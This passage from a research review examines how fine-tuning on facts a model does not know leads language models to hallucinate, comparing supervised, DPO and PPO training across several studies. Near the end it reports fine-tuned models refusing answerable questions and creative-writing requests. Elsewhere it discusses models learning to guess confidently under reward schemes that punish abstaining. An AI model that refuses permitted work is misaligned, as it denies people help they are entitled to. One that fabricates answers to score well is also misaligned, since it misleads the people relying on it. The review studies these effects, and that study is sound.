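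They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of Unknown facts. The test questions covered the same 12 relations, such as location or founder, but different facts. The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than the other three grades, which the researchers group as Known. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), when the model reproduced most of the Known targets but few of the Unknown ones. By 50 epochs it reproduced every target, and its test accuracy had fallen. The fall was larger when more of the data was Unknown.

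A dataset with more Unknown facts also has fewer Known ones, which might have explained the result. Gekhman and colleagues therefore deleted the Unknown facts and trained on the remainder. This made almost no difference at the early stopping point, but after 50 epochs the model trained without the Unknown facts was clearly better. Unknown facts did little harm until the model learned them, which is why early stopping works.

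A simple regression summarises the effect. If $K$ and $U$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown training examples that the model currently reproduces, out of $|D|$ examples in total, then test accuracy in percent is approximately

$$36.9+7.3\,\frac{K}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{U}{|D|},$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.86. For a dataset that is half Unknown, learning all the Unknown examples should cost about $0.5\times8.3\approx4.2$ points. The measured accuracy for such a dataset fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs, also a drop of 4.2, though the agreement is not independent evidence because the regression used runs like this one. On seven relations that the training data left out, the coefficients had the same signs but were less than half as large (3.2 and −3.0). Learning where an obscure village lies can therefore make the model slightly worse at naming the founder of a company.

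Training on one grade at a time shows where the accuracy goes:

| Training data | Test accuracy, early stopping | Test accuracy, 50 epochs | Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

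After 50 epochs on Unknown facts, the model answered barely half of the questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave higher overall accuracy than training on HighlyKnown ones, mainly because the model improved on other facts it partly knew. Filtering a dataset down to facts the model always gets right could therefore produce a weaker baseline than necessary.

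Early stopping preserves accuracy, but it doesn't teach the model to abstain. At its best point, the model trained on the half-Unknown dataset still answered every question and got 57% of them wrong. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the targets of the Unknown examples with "I don't know". They report the share of questions answered and the accuracy on those, from which one can work out all three outcomes:

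| Targets for Unknown facts | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| True answers | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the early stopping point, relabelling reduced right answers by 6.7 and wrong answers by 34.6 per hundred questions. The relabelled model is therefore preferable if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. Training used the ordinary supervised loss for both models.

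These results come from one model and short questions with a single correct answer. The researchers say filtering still needs testing on long answers, where it is harder to decide which parts of a target are new to the model.

### Losing known facts or learning to guess

Gekhman and colleagues think that the damage spreading to unrelated relations suggests the model had learned to give answers its knowledge didn't support. This is Schulman's explanation, but it only partly fits Gekhman and colleagues' main measurement. A model that guesses at facts it doesn't know should still recall the ones it knows, but their model lost facts it used to have.

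Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that the loss is mostly a kind of forgetting. They repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, keeping only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. In their main runs, with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, accuracy on held-out known facts reached 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. It stayed at about 96% when they trained on known facts alone. The basic finding therefore held with a different model. Full fine-tuning did add about 95% of the missing facts, but at the expense of others.

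To find the cause, the researchers invented place names and taught the model which country each was in. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented places, the name-like ones lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while the identifiers lowered it by at most 4 points at any scale. This suggests that limited capacity alone did not cause the loss, since both kinds should then have lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

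They explain the difference with a model of memory in which each subject has an internal vector $k$ and each answer an output vector $u$. A training step of size $\eta$ that teaches "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of an answer $y$ for Milan by

$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan})=\eta\,\big\langle u_y,\;u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u\big\rangle\,\big\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\,k_{\text{Milan}}\big\rangle,$$

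where $\bar u$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects look to the network. When they are similar, a push towards Greece for Bergadena is also a push towards Greece for Milan, and enough such pushes make the model misplace Milan. A related result, which *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes in its review of earlier work, is that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

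Kaplan and colleagues then mixed identifier tokens into the invented names to produce four degrees of similarity to real cities. At 10,000 new facts, forgetting rose with similarity, from 2.1 points at an average cosine similarity of 0.45 to 10.3 points at 0.71. The formula predicts this order. It is less clear why the identifiers cause so little forgetting, since 0.45 is not close to zero, and the researchers describe the account as qualitative.

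The experiment is evidence against the idea that any unknown fact makes a model careless on all inputs. It would be harder to rule out that the model learns to guess only on inputs that resemble the unfamiliar ones. "Milan" looks much more like "Bergadena" than like "Loc_fcfb46ee", so both explanations predict more damage from the places with realistic names. Neither the 2024 experiment nor this one directly tests what the model does when it does not know the answer.

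Confident errors probably begin before supervised fine-tuning. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) followed models as they learned facts about individuals and found that they made overconfident predictions about unseen individuals as soon as they began to acquire knowledge in pre-training. It also found that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damaged what the models knew about the old ones, and that mixing old facts into the new data only partly prevented this.

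Kaplan and colleagues had more success with self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch, froze a copy, and continued SFT on the full dataset with a penalty on the KL divergence between the two models' token predictions. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to about 2, while the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. Training only the attention layers also protected the known facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

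The self-distillation penalty resembles the drift penalty in preference-based training, but it uses the opposite direction of the KL divergence and is measured on the training targets instead of the model's own samples. Plain SFT has no such term. If one copy of a model gets further SFT and another gets penalised preference training, the second may retain more facts because of the penalty rather than the preferences. Adding the penalty to SFT as well would separate the two effects.

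Ordinary instruction data did less damage. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, its accuracy on held-out facts rose at first but ended at 79.5%, down from 82.0% before training. With self-distillation, it ended at 85.2%. The half-Unknown dataset is therefore a stress test, and the 15-point loss it caused is a poor estimate of the loss in a typical SFT baseline.

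### The default answer to an unfamiliar question

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked directly at questions the model can't answer. Their hypothesis is that during fine-tuning the model learns one default response for everything unfamiliar, which they call an intelligent "blind guess". If example $i$ comes with supervision $s_i$, either a target or a reward function, the default is the distribution of answers that does best on all the unfamiliar training examples without looking at the question:

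$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i).$$

When a model can't tell which answer belongs to which unfamiliar question, it minimizes the supervised loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pre-trained model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%. In the first training set, all four letters were equally common among the targets. The second had the same familiar examples, but its unfamiliar ones had only B or C as targets. Both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter and the second's approached an even split between B and C, whatever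 the right answer was.

The experiment closest to Schulman's argument used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the pre-trained model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then trained three models that differed only in their targets:

| Targets | Behaviour as questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| True answers throughout | More and more wrong answers |
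| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, true answers for the rest | More and more abstentions |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | Abstention did not vary with familiarity |

Training on the true targets taught the model to fabricate, as Schulman predicted. The model trained on random labels supports the other half of his argument, because it declined familiar questions about as readily as unfamiliar ones and so withheld answers it probably had. A developer who adds a few thousand refusals to a dataset without checking whether the model knows the answers may therefore only make it decline more often.

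In the version published in 2025, Kang and colleagues report the same pattern on TriviaQA with Mistral 7B. They concede that their hypothesis describes entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. Gekhman and colleagues' MaybeKnown results suggest that these partly familiar questions matter a good deal.

### When a reward teaches guessing

The same hypothesis applies to reinforcement learning, with the reward in place of the targets. Kang and colleagues trained models with PPO under two reward functions. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but one gave −3 for abstaining and the other gave 0. The models started from supervised versions that had learned to abstain 40% of the time on TriviaQA and 50% on MMLU, so PPO had abstentions to reinforce.

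If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$2p-3(1-p)=5p-3.$$

When abstaining scores 0, answering is better only if $5p-3>0$, which means the model must be more than 60% confident. This is the threshold $L/(1+L)$ again, with $L=1.5$ for a penalty of 3 against a gain of 2. When abstaining scores −3, answering is better if $5p-3>-3$, which holds for every $p$ above zero. A random guess among four letters scores $5\times0.25-3=-1.75$ on average, which is worse than abstaining for 0 but better than abstaining for −3.

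As expected, when questions became less familiar, models that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed more, and those that lost nothing for it abstained more. Reinforcement learning thus produced either behavior, depending on the penalty for abstaining. By the same calculation, the KnowRL reward of +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for abstaining makes abstaining the better choice when confidence is below two thirds.

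This narrows Goldberg's conclusion considerably. He argues that training a model to answer questions from memory requires reinforcement learning, because nobody knows what the model knows and supervised targets will therefore sometimes teach it to lie. But for short questions, developers can find out roughly what the model knows by asking it repeatedly. In both studies, supervised models learned to abstain when trained on targets chosen this way. Goldberg's argument is therefore an objection to choosing targets without regard to what the model knows, which was the usual practice in 2023 but isn't required by the supervised loss. Gekhman and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 have since tried to align their instruction data with what the model learned in pre-training.

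The remaining argument is mostly about the work and computation required. Grading the full dataset took Gekhman and colleagues more than 15 million model runs, and the grades apply to only one model. Reinforcement learning already collects the same kind of information because it scores the model's own answers. The difference is larger for long answers. A suitable target for a biography would include only the details the model knows, and Kang and colleagues point out that writing such targets can be expensive. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers, as FLAME does for factual prompts, avoids some of that work.

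Preference-based training can have the same problem as supervised fine-tuning. If another model wrote the preferred answers, they may contain facts that the trained model doesn't know, and DPO will still make those answers more probable. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that their findings may extend to DPO for this reason, but they did not test this. Schulman pointed out in his talk that human raters often lack the information to check a claim, so they may reward answers that merely sound right.

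### Long answers and the reward model's own ignorance

Kang and colleagues' last experiment compares SFT with reinforcement learning on long-form biographies and plot summaries of books and films. FActScore was too slow and expensive to score every answer during PPO, so they trained a reward model to imitate it, with +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. But a reward model is also a fine-tuned language model, and it can also be given claims that its training data did not cover.

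In a preliminary test on short questions, the researchers trained reward models to predict 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the reward model's predictions on unfamiliar inputs drifted towards 1, even for false answers. When all of them were incorrect, the predictions drifted towards 0. The researchers argue that scores that are too high do more damage than scores that are too low. If an invented detail gets a high score, PPO trains the language model to invent more of them, whereas a score that is too low leads it to leave something out.

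For the long answers, the standard reward model was trained on responses by GPT-3.5, and many of the true statements in them would have been unfamiliar to Llama 2. The conservative reward model was trained on Llama 2's own responses. Llama 2 is usually wrong when it writes about something unfamiliar, so the unfamiliar examples in this data mostly had low scores. Both reward models used the same prompts and 10,000 labelled examples per task. On new answers about unfamiliar subjects, the standard model gave much higher scores than FActScore, while the conservative model did not.

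The language models all started from Llama 2 7B. The supervised model learned to reproduce the first sentence of each subject's Wikipedia article, and PPO continued from there with one reward model or the other. The average shares of true facts, as scored by FActScore, were:

| Task | SFT | PPO, standard reward model | PPO, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
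| Plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

At every level of familiarity, the conservative version generated at least as many true facts as the supervised model and far fewer false ones, so its gain in precision did not come just from saying less. For *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the supervised model's output included an invented small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy, while the PPO model's output described the show as a series of short films featuring puppets.

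Most of the improvement over SFT depended on the reward model's training data. With the same algorithm, prompts and scoring of facts, replacing the standard reward model with the conservative one accounted for 11 of the 17 points gained on biographies and 26 of the 35 gained on plots. Matching the training data to what the model knows helped the reward model much as it helped the supervised models on short questions.

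FActScore supplied both the reward models' labels and the final evaluation, so errors common to both probably inflate PPO's scores somewhat. The choice of supervised baseline may matter more. Its targets came from Wikipedia, whose editors wrote them without knowing which facts Llama 2 had learned, so the baseline should fabricate if Schulman's argument is right. Kang and colleagues did not include a supervised model whose long-form targets left out unfamiliar facts, so it is unclear how much of the 17 and 35 points better targets could have recovered without reinforcement learning.

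## Building a strong supervised baseline

Kang and colleagues' Wikipedia-trained baseline was probably an easy one for PPO to beat. Anyone who wants a harder test has to decide who writes the SFT targets and whether to edit them. These are the main options:

| Targets | What they require | Attraction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers | Writers | Teach the model to follow instructions well | Facts the model doesn't know |
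| Answers written with retrieved documents or by a stronger model | A search system or a second model | Accurate and cheap | Even more facts the model doesn't know |
| Self-generated targets | Samples from the model | Mostly familiar facts | The model's own errors |
| Best-of-n fine-tuning | Several samples per prompt and a factuality scorer | Uses the same information as preference pairs | The scorer's errors, and a pull towards short answers |
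| Answers filtered to known facts | A test of what the model knows | Keeps the human style | Less detail |
| Answers that mark doubt or abstain | The same test | Teach the model when not to answer | Refusing questions it could answer |

### Retrieved facts or the model's own

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether more accurate targets produce a more accurate model. They had the pre-trained Llama-2 7B write ten biographies of each of 495 people from memory, and another ten with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Then they fine-tuned the model on each set separately.

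They also built two kinds of preference pairs for DPO. For the self-generated pairs, they compared the FActScores of the ten biographies written from memory and marked the higher one as better. For the other kind, the better answer was always a biography written with retrieval and the worse one a biography written from memory. The test asked for biographies of 183 other people, without retrieval except in the second row:

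| Model | FActScore | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pre-trained, with retrieval | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on text written from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on text written with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, self-generated pairs | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-written text as the better answer | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

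The retrieval-written targets were far more accurate, but the model trained on them was slightly less accurate. That gap of 2.2 points on 183 people is weak evidence by itself. The DPO result is much stronger evidence, because retrieval-written positives led to 14 more false claims per biography than self-generated pairs did. The retrieval-written positives usually contained details that the model could not have recalled, so DPO may have taught it to add such details, which it then had to invent. This experiment supports Gekhman and colleagues' suspicion that unfamiliar facts would also do harm in DPO.

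The result also fits John Schulman's warning about fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs, since a model with Wikipedia passages in its prompt has more facts available than the model trained on its outputs.

### Better targets compared with preference training

Lin and colleagues then moved to general instructions and the larger Llama-2 70B. They trained their ordinary baseline on 3,200 human answers from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations. They then prompted this model to identify the instructions that call for facts, which yielded 1,013. For these, they replaced the human answer with ten samples from the pre-trained model, which they prompted with five similar instructions and their human answers. They kept the human answers to the other 2,187 instructions, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. They call the result factuality-aware SFT.

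The preference data came from about 20,000 further model-written instructions. The SFT model answered each four times. For factual instructions, an automatic scorer picked the answers with the highest and lowest shares of true claims, which gave 3,315 factuality pairs for the ordinary baseline. Lin and colleagues discarded a pair if its answers differed in helpfulness by more than half a point on a five-point scale. The SFT model also ranked answers by helpfulness alone, which gave a further 18,454 pairs.

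The next table gives each model's FActScore, with the average numbers of true and false claims in brackets. Alpaca Fact here consists of 241 factual instructions and FAVA of 141. The win rate is the share of 805 general instructions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the ordinary baseline's after helpfulness DPO.

| Training | Biographies | FAVA | Alpaca Fact | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
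| SFT on human answers | 44.7 (21.1 / 26.8) | 54.4 (21.2 / 25.8) | 38.6 (16.7 / 29.0) | 27.1 |
| … then factuality DPO | 47.1 (19.8 / 23.9) | 57.9 (20.0 / 15.9) | 48.2 (17.5 / 19.0) | 40.8 |
| … then helpfulness DPO | 42.3 (24.6 / 35.0) | 52.9 (28.1 / 26.8) | 41.6 (22.9 / 34.6) | 50.0 |
| … then DPO on both | 44.9 (23.7 / 30.3) | 56.4 (27.1 / 23.3) | 45.0 (23.1 / 28.7) | 51.7 |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 49.5 (19.9 / 19.5) | 54.2 (19.3 / 22.4) | 41.4 (18.3 / 27.7) | 29.1 |
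| … then helpfulness DPO | 46.3 (24.0 / 28.7) | 55.0 (25.4 / 22.0) | 43.9 (21.6 / 28.8) | 50.4 |
| … then DPO on both | 47.9 (25.9 / 28.5) | 58.9 (29.0 / 22.2) | 48.7 (24.1 / 25.5) | 51.2 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 33.2 (23.4 / 43.6) | 47.5 (28.0 / 31.3) | 39.3 (22.3 / 36.4) | 66.2 |

On biographies, changing the supervised targets improved factuality more than keeping the old targets and adding factuality DPO. Factuality-aware SFT scored 49.5, while SFT on human answers followed by factuality DPO scored 47.1. The two models made almost the same number of true claims, but the factuality-aware SFT model made 4.4 fewer false ones. Comparing the DPO model only with its own starting point would show a gain of 2.4 points without showing that factuality-aware SFT scores another 2.4 points higher.

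The order reverses on the other two test sets. Factuality DPO scored 48.2 against 41.4 on Alpaca Fact, where it made 8.7 fewer false claims but also 0.8 fewer true ones. On FAVA it scored 57.9 against 54.2, with fewer false claims and more true ones. Factuality-aware SFT was no better on FAVA than SFT on human answers.

Lin and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Unfamiliar targets may do the most harm in biographies of obscure people, so removing them would help most there. The preference stage also had a much larger pool of varied instructions and a scorer, whereas factuality-aware SFT changed only 1,013 sets of answers, without any check on whether the new ones were true. The scorer was useful despite being rough. Ranking answers by the number of errors it found gave a Kendall correlation of only 0.34 with a ranking based on human annotation.

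The preference-trained model also did better on helpfulness, with a win rate of 40.8% compared with 29.1% for factuality-aware SFT, although its preference pairs did not reward helpfulness directly. Factuality-aware SFT won 51.2% of head-to-head comparisons with SFT on human answers, so the new targets did not make the model noticeably less helpful. Replacing all the human answers with the model's own text lowered that win rate to 48.1% and gave a score of 48.5 on biographies.

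Training the ordinary baseline for helpfulness alone lowered its FActScore on biographies from 44.7 to 42.3 as its answers became about a fifth longer, although its score on Alpaca Fact rose.

The better baseline remained useful after preference training. With both sets of preference pairs, starting from factuality-aware SFT gave scores 2.5 to 3.7 points higher than starting from SFT on human answers. Preference training still lowered the precision of the factuality-aware model's biographies from 49.5 to 47.9, because the model added 6 true claims and 9 false ones. By the earlier rule, the longer biographies are better only for a reader who thinks a false claim does less than two thirds as much harm as a true one does good. Lin and colleagues do not report a model that combines factuality-aware SFT with factuality DPO alone, which would be the most informative one for this question.

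Several smaller experiments help explain the design. When Lin and colleagues mixed human and self-generated answers for all instructions instead of separating the factual ones, SFT scored 48.4 on biographies and its win rate fell to 47.6%. Using factuality pairs for every instruction raised the ordinary baseline's biography score after DPO from 45.0 to 46.8 but lowered its win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%. Trying to score only sentences with factual content made the results worse, with a FActScore of 42.9, probably because the classifier often chose the wrong sentences. Two ways of building more factuality pairs made almost no difference.

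The comparison should also include a prompted model. In the published version, Lin and colleagues note that none of their trained models beat the pre-trained Llama-2 70B with five examples in its prompt on biographies. That model scored 53.1, with 15.3 true and 13.5 false claims. The paper also reports no significant differences on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, so a study that relied on that benchmark would have missed both effects.

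### Selecting among the model's own answers

Self-generated targets do not always help. *Stick to What You Know* applied FLAME's supervised recipe to Qwen 3 4B with a similar set of Open Assistant prompts. In biographies, 34.0% of claims were supported, compared with 36.0% after SFT on the human answers. On WildHalu, a test about 500 varied entities, the figures were 73.0% and 76.6%. A 4-billion-parameter model probably makes more mistakes in its own text than a 70-billion-parameter one, and FLAME's supervised stage trains on those mistakes along with the facts.

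Best-of-n fine-tuning scores n answers to each prompt and trains on the best. Suppose a model's biographies average 40% precision with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the scores are roughly normally distributed. The best of four will average about 50% and the best of eight about 54%. The worst of eight will average about 26%, and DPO could use it as the rejected answer.

Best-of-n fine-tuning is a demanding baseline for DPO because both can use the same samples and scores. If DPO still does better, at least part of the gain must come from something other than the scorer's information, such as the rejected answers or the drift penalty. When the baseline learns from every sample, as Tian and colleagues' did, the measured gain also includes the benefit of selecting the best samples.

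Selecting by precision also favors short answers. If each claim independently has a 40% chance of being true, an answer with four claims is entirely true about 2.6% of the time, while one with twenty almost never is. A developer can reduce this bias by comparing samples of similar length. Even then, the best of the eight samples in the example would contain many false claims, because selection keeps or rejects whole answers.

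One can instead delete the false claims and keep the rest. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman et al., 2025) compares several ways of doing this on biographies, plots and medical terms. The researchers split the model's own answers into claims, removed some, and had another model merge the rest. One filter kept claims that the matching Wikipedia article supported. Another used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal activations whether a claim is true. The researchers trained the biography probe on 250 people held out from the other data.

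To separate accuracy from brevity, they kept the same number of claims in each version of a target. They also included a control that deleted claims at random. These are the biography results:

| Targets | Mistral 7B: precision | Claims | Abstained | Llama-2 7B: precision | Claims | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% | 31.6% | 78.1 | 0% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% | 32.9% | 15.5 | 2.2% |
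| Own text, random deletion | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% | 42.2% | 15.5 | 5.6% |
| Own text, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% | 60.5% | 13.2 | 9.1% |
| Own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% | 65.9% | 12.7 | 11.9% |

The random-deletion control is the most useful row for judging other studies. With Mistral, it accounts for 24 of the 47 points gained, even though it doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones. Someone who compared the best model only with the untrained one would credit all 47 points to the probe. Checking claims against Wikipedia scored 16 to 18 points higher than random deletion, without preference training.

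Training on the probe-filtered text produced a more accurate model than training on the text checked against Wikipedia in almost every setting, even though the probe-filtered text was less accurate. Newman and colleagues think this is because the probe-filtered text matches what the model represents as true. But part of the advantage may come from vagueness. Claims that only the probe accepted contained less detail than those that only the Wikipedia check accepted, and less detailed claims, such as that someone was an actress rather than what her first role was, are easier to get right.

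The biographies lost considerable content. Multiplying Mistral's averages gives roughly 19 true and 44 false claims per biography before training, compared with 8 true and 2.5 false afterwards when the model answered. The gains partly carried over to other subjects. Mistral trained on probe-filtered plots reached 68.6% precision on biographies, although it abstained on 44.5% of them.

### Filtering human answers to familiar facts

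Self-generated text loses some of what makes human answers useful, so other researchers start from the human answer and remove what the model doesn't know. The simplest version drops whole examples. *PRISM* (2026) describes NOVA, which selects instruction data by how familiar the model is with each example. *PRISM* also mentions methods that soften the targets so that training doesn't push the model towards complete confidence in one answer. Like the drift penalty of Kaplan and colleagues, these methods change the training objective but not the facts in the data.

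For long answers, filtering claims makes more sense. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on LFRQA, a set of long human answers full of niche facts. As the share of LFRQA they used rose from 10% to 100%, the share of true claims fell from 56.5% to 50.2% in biographies and from 82.2% to 73.8% on WildHalu. They trained for only three epochs, so stopping early may protect long answers less well than it protected Gekhman and colleagues' short ones.

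Wu and colleagues then measured how uncertain the model was about each claim, using the probabilities it assigned to the claim's wording, and removed the most uncertain quarter of the claims. Models trained on more of the filtered answers were more truthful but, according to GPT-4o, less helpful. However, the researchers had told GPT-4o to ignore truthfulness, so it would rate an invented detail as highly as a real one.

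*Stick to What You Know* compares this filter with two new methods. Evidence Rewrite keeps the claims in the model's own answer that Wikipedia supports. Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and keeps the claims that the model can recall when questioned. Both methods write a refusal if too little remains. The published totals imply the following averages per prompt for Qwen 3 4B, where unsupported claims are those that the checker rejected:

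| SFT targets | Biographies: supported / unsupported | Refused, of 500 | WildHalu: supported / unsupported | Refused, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 10.1 / 18.0 | 4 | 16.1 / 4.9 | 2 |
| FLAME | 10.1 / 19.7 | 6 | 15.8 / 5.8 | 6 |
| Uncertain claims removed | 10.1 / 12.3 | 3 | 16.2 / 3.8 | 0 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 7.3 / 10.0 | 6 | 15.7 / 3.9 | 1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 5.1 / 4.0 | 252 | 12.3 / 2.3 | 55 |

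Removing uncertain claims kept the model's supported claims and cut nearly a third of the unsupported ones in biographies, which makes it a good default for a supervised baseline. Switching to Recall Rewrite removes more false claims but also loses some true ones. On biographies, the switch is worthwhile if a false claim does more than 0.6 times as much harm as a true one does good, but on WildHalu the threshold is about 2.7.

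Recall Rewrite's advantage looks much larger in the headline scores because this version of FActScore counts every refusal as fully supported. Recall Rewrite scores 76.4 on biographies, compared with 34.1 for SFT on human answers, but it refused 252 of the 500 requests. Its average on the other 248 must therefore have been about 52%, and those requests were probably about better-known people.

The best evidence that familiarity itself matters comes from an experiment that varied only the share of claims in the training targets that the model already knew. Each training set had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The factual claims in the ordinary answers were all known to the model, half known, or all unknown. In biographies written by the resulting models, 51.8% of claims were supported when all the training claims were known, 39.5% when half were known, and 39.1% when none were, so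 making only half the claims known barely helped.

The models refused 214, 13 and 4 times, although each had been trained on 302 refusals. When the ordinary answers contain facts the model hasn't learned, they probably train it to answer even when it lacks the knowledge, which cancels out the effect of the refusals. The targets also became somewhat shorter as the share of known claims fell, which the researchers could not control, and they tested only one model.

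A comparison using OLMo 3 7B gives a result similar to FLAME's. Official checkpoints are available after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with automatically verifiable rewards. On biographies, 30.7%, 45.7% and 51.8% of their claims were supported, respectively, and on WildHalu all three scored between 76.6% and 78.5%. SFT on Recall Rewrite targets alone reached 47.3% on biographies and 82.7% on WildHalu. That model beat all three official checkpoints on WildHalu and scored between the DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints on biographies, though it made fewer supported claims than either of those two. The training data differed, so the comparison can't establish which kind of training is better, but it shows that a weak official SFT checkpoint can make the later stages look more necessary than they are.

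### Why long answers are hard to relabel

Long answers have no substitute as simple as the "I don't know" that can replace an unfamiliar short answer. An invented target might read, "Born in Lyon in 1871, she left for Paris at twenty and won a medal there two years later." Suppose the model knows the birthplace and the medal but not the birth year. Deleting "in 1871" still leaves the birth year implied if the next paragraph gives the year of the medal. If the model also doesn't know when she left for Paris, "two years later" has no known date to count from.

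A program also has to determine what the model knows about each claim. Probabilities take little compute, but they depend on the claim's wording and its position in the answer. Questions are more direct but can give the answer away. For example, "At what age did the painter leave Lyon for Paris?" reveals both cities. Recall Rewrite therefore asks five questions about each claim and samples two answers to each. It counts the claim as known if at least two questions get an answer that agrees with it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. An answer with 15 factual claims needs 75 questions and 150 sampled answers before rewriting can start.

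Under this rule, 79.4% of the factual claims in the Open Assistant answers counted as known for Qwen 3 4B. The true boundary between known and unknown facts is less sharp, and a strict filter would remove many partly known facts, the kind that helped Gekhman and colleagues' model.

Finally, another language model has to turn the remaining claims back into readable text. That model may introduce its own style or refusal habits, so a baseline trained on rewritten answers can differ from one trained on the originals in more than factual accuracy. The cleanest control would be to train on the original answers after passing them through the same rewriter with no claims removed.

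### Teaching a supervised model to express doubt

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao et al., 2023) is an early method for using SFT to teach a model when to refuse. The pre-trained model answers each training question once. The training target is the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The main version therefore still trains on unfamiliar facts but labels them as doubtful. An alternative version replaces the answer with the expression of doubt.

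The R-Tuning paper reports average precision, which ranks a model's answers by confidence and averages the accuracy at each point down the list. The score is high when the right answers come first. With LLaMA-13B on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, R-Tuning scored 94.4 against 94.0 for ordinary SFT on familiar subject areas, and 77.3 against 64.1 on new ones. With the smaller LLaMA-7B, however, R-Tuning scored lower than ordinary SFT on the new areas, 74.6 against 78.1.

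A variant identifies doubtful questions without an answer key. It samples ten answers to each question and marks the half of the questions with the most varied answers as "unsure". On ParaRel, this variant usually beat the original. It also beat an ordinary SFT model that answered each test question ten times and used the agreement between its answers as confidence. Training can thus replace some of the repeated sampling that developers would otherwise need when the model is in use.

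The same idea applies to models that search for documents before answering, which may be able to answer a question only with the right passage. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses R-Tuning in this setting, along with a method that adds context to the training prompts and trains the model to refuse when the system lacks the knowledge.

R-Tuning refused 87% to 99% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable ones, while ordinary SFT refused between 1% and 35%. Those percentages can't distinguish a model that recognises unanswerable questions from one that refuses everything. A test of over-refusal needs answerable questions as well, and *Stick to What You Know* includes equal numbers of both. The published precision and recall imply these refusal rates:

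| Test | SFT on human answers: unanswerable / answerable refused | Recall Rewrite: unanswerable / answerable refused |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with false premises | 57% / 12% | 64% / 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% / 12% | 66% / 27% |
| Real questions with a noun replaced by an invented one | 51% / 24% | 79% / 47% |

With Recall Rewrite, the model refused roughly twice as many answerable questions in all three tests. It still had the best F1 score on each, since F1 combines the precision and recall of refusals and gives no direct credit for answering. On questions with false premises, its overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.8%. The model also refused tasks where facts hardly matter, including 30 of 541 prompts on a test of instruction following, mostly requests for creative writing.

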